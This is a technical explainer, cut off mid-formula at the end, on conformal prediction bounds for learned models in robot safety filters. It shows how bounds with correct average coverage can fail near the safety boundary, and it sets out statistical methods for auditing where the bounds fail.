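# Calibrated bounds on model error near the safety boundary: average coverage and state-conditional coverage

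## Calibrated error bounds in a robot's safety filter

A calibrated error bound is a number, computed from held-out data, that a learned model's error exceeds with at most a stated probability, such as 10%. Robots need these bounds because they increasingly act on learned models, such as neural networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle from camera images or predict the robot's next state from its current state and next command. The distribution of a network's errors is not known in advance, but conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods from the late 1990s, can compute a bound from a sample of past errors. It assumes nothing about the network and makes a fairly weak assumption about the data. The usual guarantee holds on average over the states the robot visits, but collisions depend on a small and unusual share of those states, in which the robot is close to something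 or moving fast.

### The barrier value and the margin

Take a car that drives straight towards a wall. Its state x consists of a distance d in metres and a speed v in metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. With those brakes the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the quantity

h(x) = d − v²/10

is the room left over after an emergency stop. Control engineers call such a quantity a barrier value: it is positive in safe states, zero at the safety boundary and negative beyond it. The boundary is not the wall itself. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m, so 35 m from the wall h is already −5 and no amount of braking will prevent the crash.

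A safety filter changes a controller's proposed action to a safe one when the proposed action would lead to an unsafe state (*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, 2026). In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) look for the safe action nearest to the proposed one.

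The filter also needs a rule for when to step in. If it waited until the barrier value h reached zero, it would have to brake at full force every time. A common rule lets h shrink by at most a fixed fraction per time step. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) uses this rule. Suppose the fraction is 10% and a time step lasts a tenth of a second. A car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s has h = 10, so h must be at least 9 in the next state. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², h would drop to about 8.6, so the filter rejects that action. Coasting brings h to exactly 9, so the filter substitutes coasting. When the condition is linear in the action, finding the substitute is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every time step.

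All of this supposes that the car knows its state. Suppose instead that it knows its speed but gets the distance from a neural network, and write x̂ for the estimated state. If h changes by at most L per unit of error (L is a Lipschitz constant, in the mathematician's term) and the error is at most q, then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L·q.

For the car, L is 1, because a metre of error in the distance shifts h by a metre. The filter now applies its rule to the right-hand side. As long as the error is within q, keeping the right-hand side above zero keeps the true state safe.

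Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, make this subtraction for a robot that must keep the robot it follows in its camera's view. They point out that a moderate error near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses the same subtraction for a model of motion, where q bounds the error in the predicted next state. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, take the lowest safety value among all states within the error bound of the estimate instead of using L. Around an obstacle, this is equivalent to treating the obstacle as larger than it is.

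If the network also estimated the speed, an error of 1 m/s would shift the stopping distance by about 2 m at 10 m/s and by about 4 m at 20 m/s. A single L has to cover the highest speed the car may reach, so it can make the filter more cautious than necessary at lower speeds. Lee and colleagues note that turning a bound on the error into a guarantee of safety always requires some extra assumption of this kind.

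### From nineteen errors to a bound

The number q comes from split conformal prediction. The engineer splits the data, fits the model on one part, and holds out the other n examples as a calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the procedure, which for the car runs as follows.

1. Run the model on each calibration example and compute an error score, here the absolute difference between estimated and true distance. (The literature calls it a nonconformity score.)
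2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as q the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the miscoverage the engineer will tolerate, meaning the share of cases in which the error exceeds the bound, and the brackets stand for rounding up. If that rank is larger than n, q is infinite.

Suppose there are 19 scores, in centimetres: 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 31, 36, 42, 55, 70 and 130. With α = 0.1 the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is 70 cm. Suppose the filter uses this q for a car that estimates its distance at 20 m and drives at 10 m/s. The barrier value after subtraction is 9.3, and the next one must be at least 8.37. Coasting would give 8.3, so the car now has to brake slightly, at about 0.34 m/s². With α = 0.05 the rank is 19, and q rises to 130 cm because of a single bad estimate. A 5% level needs at least 19 calibration examples. The survey *Formal Verification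 and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition as n ≥ (1−α)/α, so a 1% level needs at least 99.

The guarantee comes from ranking the car's next error among the 19 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds q, the 18th smallest old score, only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has probability 2/20, so it stays within q with probability 90%. The n+1 in the formula counts the new error. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so the procedure is not overly conservative on average.

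The 90% guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor network produces large scores and hence a large q. It also holds for any choice of score, so the engineer can pick one that fits the danger. For example, underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early, so the score could be the estimated distance minus the true one. This score is never larger than the absolute difference, so its q is no larger either. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a one-sided score of this kind, the amount by which a learned safety value overestimates the safety that the robot actually achieves.

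### Exchangeability, time steps and runs

The condition that nothing sets the new error apart is called exchangeability. It requires the n calibration examples and the test example to have the same joint distribution in whatever order they are listed. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Suganda and Hu get exchangeability for a robot by assuming that the controller, the sensors and perception software, the class of environment and the distribution of starting states are the same in calibration and in use. Scores collected in dry daylight therefore give no guarantee in rain, and switching the safety filter on after calibrating with it off changes the controller. Reusing training examples for calibration also breaks exchangeability, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, which makes the scores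 too small.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) calibrates a model of motion on single time steps, each consisting of a state, a command and the state that followed. Time steps are easy to collect, since a ten-second drive at ten steps per second yields a hundred. But neighbouring steps of one drive resemble each other, and a hundred steps from a single drive are not exchangeable with a step from a new drive. One step picked at random from each of a hundred independent drives would be exchangeable with a step picked the same way from the next drive. Even then, at 10% miscoverage per time step, the model's error exceeds the bound ten times on average in a drive of a hundred steps.

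The other common unit is a whole run, meaning one complete trajectory. Jahanshahi and Chen score each run by its largest estimation error at any sampling time. With probability at least 1−α, the error in a new run then stays within q at all sampling times simultaneously, however the errors within a run depend on one another. Between sampling times, they need a separate assumption about how fast the error can grow. But each run gives only one score, however long it is, and q is larger because the worst error in a run is larger than a typical one.

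### What the probability averages over

The probability in the guarantee so far, P(error ≤ q) ≥ 1−α, is taken over random draws of both the calibration set, which determines q, and the test state, or the test run if runs are the unit. Lindemann and colleagues check the guarantee by simulation. In each of 500 repetitions, they draw a new calibration set and a new test example, and they count how often the bound holds. For a target of 95%, they get 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

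An engineer has one calibration set and one q, rather than 500 repetitions, and the car will be in particular states. The engineer can therefore ask how often the bound holds given this calibration set, or how often it holds in a particular state. Researchers call both "conditional" coverage, which causes a lot of confusion. Vovk (2012) separated the two meanings in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

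Coverage given the calibration set is easier to analyze. If the examples are independent draws and the scores have a continuous distribution, a calibration set's coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1) whenever these are whole numbers. For 19 scores and α = 0.1, the mean coverage is the target 90%, but about 42% of calibration sets produce a q that covers less than 90% of future errors, and about 8% produce one that covers less than 80%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to about one percentage point.

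An engineer who wants 90% from the set actually drawn, with confidence 1−β, can calibrate at a level raised by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence this means calibrating at 93.9%. The formula is crude for small sets and gives an infinite q below 170 examples at these settings, where an exact binomial version, also in Vovk, manages with 29. Both need independent examples, and exchangeability alone is not enough, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress. Lee and colleagues choose this kind of guarantee for cruise control because a single calibration set stays in force for as long as the car operates. (Their bound concerns the acceleration of the car in front, but the statistics are the same.)

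More data of the same kind does not fix poor coverage in a given state. As n grows, q approaches the 90th percentile of the errors from all states mixed together. If the network makes larger errors at 20 m/s than at 5 m/s, this q can remain too small for the fast states and too large for the slow ones. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that has the correct overall error rate of 5% but is wrong for 10% of men and no women.

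Write E for the error score in a new case and X for the state in which it occurs. The guarantees that concern the state are then these:

- Marginal coverage: P(E ≤ q) ≥ 1−α, on average over all states visited.
- Region coverage: P(E ≤ q_k, given that X lies in region k) ≥ 1−α, for each of a finite number of regions of the state space, each with its own bound q_k.
- Conditional coverage: P(E ≤ q(x), given that X = x) ≥ 1−α, at every single state x, with a bound that may vary from state to state.

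In all three, the probability still averages over the calibration set. Marques and Berenson call region coverage "local", while Angelopoulos and colleagues call it "bin-wise". For coverage at a single state, Angelopoulos and colleagues use "test-conditional" and Vovk uses "object conditional". From here on, "conditional coverage" alone means coverage at every state, and a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn is described in full.

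Calibrating on whole runs does not give either of the stronger kinds of coverage. Jahanshahi and Chen state that their guarantee is marginal over runs and does not hold for a particular state or trajectory. Marques and Berenson warn that a marginal bound can fail badly in parts of the state space with few calibration examples. For the car, those are probably the states near the boundary. In ordinary driving, h is mostly tens of metres, and an error larger than 70 cm changes nothing at that distance. Only a few examples come from states with h below a metre, where the same error can make the car hit the wall.

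## How a correct average hides failures near the safety boundary

A short calculation shows how often a bound can fail in rare states and still keep its guarantee. Divide the state space into K regions. The robot spends a share p_k of its time steps in region k, and in a share m_k of those steps the model's error E exceeds the bound q. Call each such step a miss. Every step belongs to exactly one region, so the overall miscoverage is

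P(E > q) = p₁·m₁ + p₂·m₂ + … + p_K·m_K.

The marginal guarantee limits this sum to α, but it does not limit how the misses divide among the regions. No term is negative, so no single term can exceed α, and therefore

m_k ≤ min(1, α/p_k).

With α = 5%, miscoverage can be at most 10% in a region where the robot spends half its time, and at most 50% in a region where it spends a tenth of its time. If the robot spends less than 5% of its time in a region, the bound could fail on every visit there and the average would still be correct.

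### A robot with three kinds of state

Suppose an indoor delivery robot uses a neural network to estimate its distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. Its barrier value h is again the room left after an emergency stop. We group its states by h into far, middle and near, and assume that the errors in each group are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in far states, 4 cm in middle states and 10 cm in near ones. If an engineer calibrates on a large sample of all steps pooled together, the 95% bound is about 4.7 cm.

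| | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time steps | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 cm | 4 cm | 10 cm |
| Misses with the pooled bound of 4.7 cm | 2% | 24% | 64% |
| Contribution to overall miscoverage (percentage points) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| The region's own 95% bound | 3.9 cm | 7.8 cm | 19.6 cm |

The contributions add up to 5 percentage points, so the pooled bound achieves its 95% coverage on average. But in near states, the error exceeds the bound in almost two steps out of three. The bound would have to be more than four times as large to cover 95% of the errors there.

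The size of q barely reflects these failures. Suppose the errors in near states were ten times larger, with a standard deviation of one metre. The bound would rise only from 4.7 to 4.9 cm, and it would fail in 96% of near steps. A quantile depends on how many scores lie above it, not how far above, and most of the near-state scores were already above it.

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, measured the same effect in simulation. Their robot drives across flat maps with normal and slippery ground. Its motion model is accurate on normal ground but does not account for slippery ground, which amplifies the robot's movements by a factor of 1.3. For each map, they calibrated one 90% bound on steps from that map, then checked it against 10,000 simulated outcomes for each test state and command. On all four maps, the bound covered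 100% of outcomes on normal ground but between 62% and 72% on slippery ground.

The bound never failed on normal ground, so the full 10% allowance for misses went to slippery ground, where the miss rate equaled the α/p limit. If overall coverage was on target, slippery ground made up roughly a quarter to a third of the steps. If it had been as rare as the near states in the table, the bound could have failed there every time and still met the overall target.

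### Why large errors and danger tend to coincide

The identity holds wherever the large errors occur, but in robots they often occur in dangerous states, mostly for physical reasons.

Speed is the most obvious example because it both lengthens the stopping distance and brings in forces that a simple model leaves out. For quadrotors, *NeuroBEM* (2021) describes aerodynamic effects as insignificant at low speed but as the model's dominant defect in fast or agile flight. For cars, a tyre's sideways force grows in proportion to its slip while the slip is small, then levels off. A model that assumes the force keeps growing in proportion overestimates the grip. This error is unsafe because the car seems able to brake and turn harder than it can. *CAPE* (2026), which evaluates controllers for autonomous racing, notes that simplified vehicle models diverge from real behaviour at high accelerations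 and near the friction limits.

Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, measured how model error depends on the state of an Audi A6. They drove it through Braunschweig and on a test track, using a precise onboard satellite and inertial sensor as the reference. One model they tested, a neural network, estimates the car's velocity from the last 50 readings of its ordinary sensors. In drives whose lateral acceleration stayed below 0.5 g, the network's mean error in lateral velocity was 0.016 m/s. In harder drives it was 0.06 m/s, nearly four times as large. The network was still more accurate than the best physical model, whose error rose from 0.021 to 0.10 m/s, so learning reduced the errors but did not make them equal across driving conditions.

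These are averages, and coverage depends on the whole distribution. But if the errors were normally distributed around zero in both groups, a bound that covers 95% of them in gentle drives would fail about 60% of the time in hard ones. The difference is probably even larger at the hard moments themselves, since those drives also include calm stretches.

Motion blur in camera images increases as objects get closer. A point that passes sideways at speed v and distance d crosses the image at v/d radians per second, so halving the distance doubles the blur for the same exposure time. *Event-based SLAM Benchmark for High-Speed Maneuvers* (2026) likewise notes that blur is unlikely when the scene is far away, even at high speed, but can occur in gentle motion when the camera is close to the scene. *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* (2025) reports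 severe blur even at moderate speeds for cameras that point down at the ground.

Nearby surfaces can disturb a robot's motion. *Disturbance-Aware Flight for Aerial Robots in Narrow Space* (2026) reports that the estimated vertical disturbance on a flying robot averaged 1.4 N close to the ground and 1.3 N close to a ceiling, compared with 0.5 N at a height of 0.6 m, where neither surface had much effect. A model fitted to flight in open air would miss most of that difference. Contact is even harder to predict, because a part that touches an edge may stick, slide or jump. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) treats the resulting uncertainty as discontinuous and multimodal, meaning the possible next states can form several separate clusters.

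Sometimes the safety boundary is the edge of the sensor's field of view. Suganda and Hu's robot follows a leader by camera, and its estimates get worse towards the edge of the image, where it is about to lose sight of the leader.

Dangerous states are also rare in training data. Bou Ghosn and colleagues collected data on a test track at accelerations of up to 1 g, but their million samples are still skewed towards gentle driving. Training usually minimises the average error, and improving predictions in states that make up 2% of a network's training data reduces that average only slightly. The engineer then calibrates the network using another average over much the same mixture of states.

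This does not always hold. A stereo camera, for example, measures distance by comparing two views, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Its large errors may well occur in states far from the safety boundary.

### From a miss to a collision

A miss is not yet an accident. Write e for the estimated distance minus the true one, so that a positive e is an overestimate. As with the car, an error in the distance shifts h by the same amount, and the filter subtracts q from the estimated barrier value. Call what remains after this subtraction the slack, s. The true barrier value is then

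h(x) = s + q − e,

and it is negative only if e > q + s. The error has to point in the unsafe direction, and it has to use up the slack as well as the margin.

*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a one-sided error score to calibrate margins for drones that fly through caves and collapsed buildings. It scores only places within 0.6 m of a surface, since an overestimate farther away hardly matters.

In the three-region example, half of the misses in near states are overestimates. If the robot has no slack, e exceeds the pooled bound of 4.7 cm in 32% of near steps. A slack of 5 cm reduces this to 17%, 10 cm to 7%, and 20 cm to less than 1%. In a far state with a metre of slack, a harmful error would have to exceed fifty standard deviations, which will never happen. The danger of the pooled bound therefore depends a good deal on the controller. One that takes the shortest path around every corner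 will keep reaching the filter's limit and spend many steps with hardly any slack.

How long the estimate stays wrong also matters, because the robot can only do so much damage before the next correct estimate. The car in the earlier example drives at 10 m/s, 20 m from a wall, with h = 10. If a bad estimate lets it accelerate at 2 m/s² for one time step of a tenth of a second, h falls by about 1.4 m, and the car would need about seven such steps in a row to reach the boundary. If h is only one metre, the car crosses the boundary within a single step, before the next estimate can correct the error.

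Misses are quite likely to come in long series, because their causes last longer than one time step. Blur lasts as long as the robot moves fast, and a misleading reflection lasts as long as the robot faces the reflecting surface. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,000 runs of a small racing car that steers around a corner using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Most of the perception error occurred near the corner, and the car came closest to the wall just after it. The controller steers fully left or right depending on the sign of the car's estimated deviation from the path, so an error that flips the sign turns the wheels the wrong way where the car has little room to recover.

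### When the average is enough

Marginal coverage has a reasonable defence. The chance that the robot is near the boundary and the error exceeds the bound is p·m for the near region, which is at most α. In the example, it is 1.3% per step, or 0.64% counting only overestimates. Misses in far states are harmless, so accidents should be rarer than misses. Suganda and Hu make this point about their own guarantee, which is pessimistic because it treats every miss as a possible failure.

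The defence of average coverage is strongest when the engineer calibrates on whole runs. If the filter keeps the robot safe whenever the bound holds, then with α = 1% at most 1% of runs end in a collision, wherever in the state space the bound fails. An operator who cares only about this percentage, and whose future runs resemble the calibration runs, does not need region coverage.

With a guarantee per time step, the same argument is much weaker. At ten steps per second, the delivery robot goes through 36,000 steps in an hour and spends 720 of them in near states. The error exceeds the pooled bound in about 460 of those, and about 230 of the misses are overestimates. Many will do no harm, thanks to slack or short duration, but the 5% guarantee gives the operator no way of telling how many. (Lowering α for all states would reduce the number, at the price of a wider margin everywhere.)

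The average also depends on how the robot divides its time. Suppose the operator moves the robot to a building with narrower corridors, where it spends 50% of its steps in far states, 30% in middle ones and 20% in near ones. The network is as accurate in each region as before, but the pooled bound now fails in 21% of steps instead of 5% because the new mixture breaks exchangeability. A separate bound for each of the three regions would still cover 95% of the errors in that region, as long as the distribution of errors within each region stays the same.

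An average over states can also be an average over people. If most of the states near the safety boundary occur at one busy doorway, the robot's good record in an empty corridor does little to protect the people who use that doorway.

### The cost of a wide margin in calm states

The pooled bound can also be too large where the model is accurate. In the example the excess hardly matters, because the 4.7 cm bound is only 8 mm larger than necessary for far states. Marques and Berenson found a much larger excess. Their bound is an ellipsoid around the predicted next state, and on normal ground its volume was 40 to 53 times that of the smallest ellipsoid of the same shape that would have reached 90% coverage. The state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, so the bound was about two and a half times as wide as necessary in each direction.

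The difference depends on how the share of time the robot spends in difficult states compares with α. If that share is well below α, nearly all of the large errors can lie above the quantile, so the bound stays small and fails in the difficult states. If it is well above α, as with the slippery ground, the quantile falls well within the range of large errors, and the bound is larger than the calm states need. In the simulation, the bound was much too large on normal ground and still too small on slippery ground.

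A wide margin in a far state does as little harm as a miss there, because the filter would not step in anyway. It does the most harm where the robot is close to something but easy to predict. Suppose the example also included slow docking as a fourth kind of state, with errors as small as those in far states. To dock, the robot has to come within 10 cm of its charging station. The 95% bound for docking states alone is 3.9 cm, which would allow that. If an engineer responded to the failures in near states by using 19.6 cm everywhere, the robot could never recharge.

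Larger bounds also leave planners with fewer options. In the experiments in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the planner's success rate stayed high over the range tested but fell as the required coverage rose, because a larger bound shrinks both the free space and the goal area. The problem is worse in caves. Kim and Kim point out that a drone can hit the wall if the margin is too small, but a margin that is too large closes the passage, and there may be no wider way around. The planner then finds no path that keeps the required margin, and the drone stops making progress.

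## Auditing a bound to find where it fails

An audit compares the bound with the model's actual errors and looks for states in which it fails more often than α. The engineer needs a record of the model's predictions and the true outcomes, but doesn't need access to the network's internals. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, call such a record an audit trail. They designed their methods to find groups of people for whom a predictive model works badly, and the same statistics apply to groups of states. The six steps below return to the delivery robot, whose pooled 95% bound of 4.7 cm fails in 64% of near-boundary steps.

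### Step 1: log fresh runs

The audit needs runs that the engineer used for neither training nor calibration, because q covers about 95% of the calibration examples by construction, regardless of how it performs on new ones. As in calibration, these runs should have the safety filter on and use the usual controller in the usual places.

For every time step, the log should contain the run number, the state, the barrier value, the speed, the signed error e (estimated minus true distance) and whether the step was a hit or a miss. The true distance has to come from an instrument much more accurate than the model.

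With a perception model, each state has a true barrier value and an estimated one. If the robot is 10 cm from the boundary and the network overestimates the distance by 40 cm, the estimated barrier value is 50 cm. A table sorted by estimates would list this dangerous miss among the middle states. Sorting by the true value avoids that problem but creates another, because the true distance is the quantity the network predicts. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn against groups formed by the outcome. In their example, a correct interval for a normally distributed quantity has zero coverage in a group made up of only the most extreme outcomes.

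Logging both values and making both tables is therefore useful. The table by true value gives the miss rate when the robot is actually close to the boundary, and the table by estimated value gives it when the filter estimates that the robot is close. The filter can switch to a larger bound based only on information available at the time. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026), which tracks coverage over time within separate regimes, likewise uses only regimes known when the prediction is made.

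### Step 2: tabulate misses by barrier value and speed

The audit starts with a table that has a row for each range of barrier values and a column for each range of speeds. The engineer should fix the ranges before looking at the errors. Using more cells shows more precisely where the bound fails but leaves less data in each cell, a tradeoff that *Colorful Pinball* (2025) notes for groups in general. If the miss rate is 5%, a cell needs 475 independent steps for the standard error of its estimated miss rate to be one percentage point.

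Each miss rate needs a confidence interval. The textbook interval, the rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable near 0 and 1, and it has zero width when there are no misses. For such cases, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends Wilson's interval or the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. The upper end of a 95% exact interval is the miss rate at which the observed number of misses or fewer would have a 2.5% probability. The lower end is the rate at which the observed number or more would have that probability. For 20 hits in 20 steps, the exact interval for coverage extends down to 83.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% requires at least 59 independent steps without a miss.

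Suppose the delivery robot's audit consists of ten runs of 1,000 steps each. They contain 200 near steps, of which 128 are misses. The exact interval for the miss rate is 57% to 71%.

### Step 3: resample whole runs

That interval is too narrow because it treats the 200 steps as independent. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses exact intervals for the failure rate of learned controllers, but it counts whole episodes and resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each one, whereas steps within a run have no such reset. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, consecutive jobs are also dependent, since each job depends on how the previous one left the workspace. It concludes that interval estimates must use the run as the unit or account for the dependence within runs.

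The loss can be large. If each run contributes m near steps, and ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same run in whether they are misses, then n steps carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 20 near steps per run and ρ = 0.3, the 200 steps are worth about 30, and the interval widens to roughly 47% to 81%. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 10.

The engineer does not have to know ρ. The usual method is to resample runs:

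1. Draw ten runs at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the steps of each drawn run and compute the miss rate in near states.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the simulations of *Composite empirical likelihood for multisample clustered data* (2016), intervals that ignored the clusters performed poorly, while intervals from resampled clusters mostly had coverage close to the nominal 95%. Resampling the steps within each run as well is unnecessary. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) advises against this when estimating correlation within clusters, because drawing the same observation twice makes the members of a cluster look more alike than they are.

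Ten runs are few, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that methods which adjust for clusters can be unreliable with few runs. Resampling also fails if there were no misses, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero. A cruder method works in both cases. The engineer picks one near step at random from each run and computes the exact interval for those ten steps, which are independent if the runs are. If six of the ten are misses, the interval is 26% to 88%. This is too wide to be very informative, but it probably reflects what ten runs can show. By the same method, certifying a miss rate below 5% in near states takes at least 59 runs that visit them.

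Even whole runs may not be independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can share a setup or an operator. If lighting differs from day to day and affects the network, the engineer should resample whole days rather than individual runs.

### Step 4: search for regions nobody named

A table can only reveal failures along the variables the engineer thought of. If the network misjudges distances to glass doors when the robot turns, the misses will be spread over many cells of a table organized by barrier value and speed. Several tools automatically search for regions where the bound fails.

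#### The coverage gap by group

Divide the states into K groups and let C_k be the share of hits in group k. The coverage gap is the average distance from the target,

(|C₁ − (1−α)| + … + |C_K − (1−α)|) / K.

Braun and colleagues also define a version of the gap that weights each group by its number of steps. For the robot's three regions, the unweighted gap is 0.27 and the weighted gap is 0.055. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) counts only shortfalls, which gives 0.26 here. It also reports the shortfall of the worst group, which is 0.59.

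All of these figures depend on the choice of groups. When there are no obvious groups, researchers often form them with a clustering algorithm, which can fail badly. Braun and colleagues generated data with eight input features, of which only the first affected the size of the errors. They compared a 90% bound of constant width, whose true average coverage gap was 0.098, with an ideal bound that covered exactly 90% everywhere. With 1,500 test examples, the gap measured across the clusters was 0.016 for the constant bound and 0.014 for the ideal one. The clusters were based on all eight features, so most of them mixed states with small and large errors.

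#### Worst-slab coverage

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, instead search for low coverage in slabs of the state space. A slab is the set of states x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v is a direction and a and b are limits. In a plane, it is a straight strip. For each direction, the method finds the slab with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a share δ of the data. The worst-slab coverage is the lowest value over all directions tried. In their experiments, they drew 1,000 directions at random and set δ to 20%.

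For a robot, the worst coverage found depends heavily on δ, the minimum share of steps the slab must contain. With δ = 20%, the delivery robot's worst slab along the barrier value consists of all near and middle states plus the closest far ones, and its coverage is 83%. With δ = 10%, coverage is 68%. The slab shrinks to the near states only with δ = 2%, and coverage there is 36%. The engineer should also add the barrier value to the state as its own coordinate and include it among the directions, because a boundary like that of the car in the first section is a curve in distance and speed, which no straight strip can follow.

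A small δ makes the result noisy. The method reports the lowest of a very large number of coverage figures, and that figure is usually low partly by chance. Suppose 50 separate groups of 100 independent steps all have a true coverage of 95%. The worst group will have about ten misses on average, an apparent coverage of 90%. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, worst-slab coverage was 74% for the constant bound and only 79% for the ideal bound, whose true coverage was 90% in every slab. The figure for the ideal bound was still too low with 50,000 examples. They show that this underestimate grows with the number of features.

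Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, remove the bias by splitting the test data. They find the worst slab on one part, for example 25%, and measure its coverage on the rest. If coverage is correct everywhere, this figure should equal the target whichever slab the search picked. They point out that a good result does not prove that coverage is correct everywhere. The failures may not lie in a slab, or the search may have picked the wrong one.

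#### The excess risk of the target coverage

Braun and colleagues turn the search for failures into a prediction problem. If coverage is 1−α in every state, knowing the state does not help predict whether the bound will hold at the next step. If a classifier trained on states and whether the bound held in each predicts better than the constant 1−α, conditional coverage fails.

Write Z = 1 for a hit and Z = 0 for a miss, c(x) for the true coverage in state x, and ĉ(x) for the classifier's prediction of it. Choose a loss function ℓ that is proper, meaning that the expected loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability. The excess risk of the target coverage, ERT, is the average over the test steps of

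ℓ(1−α, Z) − ℓ(ĉ(x), Z).

With the squared loss (ĉ(x) − Z)², it estimates the average squared gap between c(x) and 1−α. Braun and colleagues recommend a different loss, which makes ERT an estimate of the average absolute gap. For N test steps, this L₁ version works out as

L₁-ERT = (1/N) · Σ sgn(ĉ(xᵢ) − (1−α)) · (Zᵢ − (1−α)),

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The formula resembles a bet. With α = 5%, if the classifier predicts too little coverage in a state, a miss there adds 0.95 to the sum and a hit subtracts 0.05. If it predicts too much coverage, a hit adds 0.05 and a miss subtracts 0.95.

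This is a lower bound on the true average gap because the classifier's mistakes can only reduce the expected value. A state with true coverage c(x) contributes +|c(x) − (1−α)| in expectation if the classifier is on the correct side of 1−α, and −|c(x) − (1−α)| if it is on the wrong side. The same argument holds for every proper loss, because no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability. A single estimate can still exceed the true gap by chance, so it needs an interval from resampled runs.

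This argument requires testing the classifier on data it was not trained on. Braun and colleagues divide the examples at random into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate. For a robot, each part must consist of whole runs. Otherwise the classifier can learn that misses were common in one run, recognise neighbouring steps of that run in the test part, and appear to have found a kind of state where misses are common.

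In the experiment with eight features, L₁-ERT was 0.091 for the constant bound, close to the true value of 0.098, and −0.005 for the ideal bound. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that such small negative values occur by chance and count as zero. Of the ten or so measures compared, only L₁-ERT and its squared version gave the right result for both bounds with 1,500 examples.

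The result depends on the classifier. Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on eight real datasets by the average share each recovered of the largest L₁-ERT found by any method. LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, recovered 69%, while predicting from clusters recovered 34%. A large pretrained model recovered 73% but needed a graphics processor and took about seven times as long. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* uses logistic regression, which is linear, and describes its results as a diagnostic for that class of classifiers only. A linear classifier would probably fail to detect the errors of a bound that fails at both low and high speeds but not in between.

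ERT also has signed versions. The undercoverage part sums only over steps where the classifier predicts coverage below 1−α, and the overcoverage part sums over steps where it predicts coverage above 1−α. To test this, Braun and colleagues took a bound with 90% coverage everywhere and set the target to 80%. The overcoverage part was about 0.10 and the undercoverage part was about zero, as they should be. When a bound meets its average target exactly, the two parts must be equal because surpluses and shortfalls cancel out. For the delivery robot, each part is 0.027. If the parts differ, the average is off target, perhaps because the building has changed since calibration.

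#### How many states, and how bad

An average gap of 0.055 could come from a small shortfall in many states or a large one in a few. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict hits, but they report the share of undercovered cases and their average shortfall separately. For the robot, the share is 10% and the average shortfall is 0.27. Both measures are computed directly from the classifier's predictions, so noise in those predictions can produce a gap where none exists, and the lower-bound argument for ERT does not apply to them.

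Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proposes the variance V of the coverage across states as the measure. A classical inequality by Cantelli then limits how many states can be bad. For any share δ, coverage is at least

1 − α − √(V·(1−δ)/δ)

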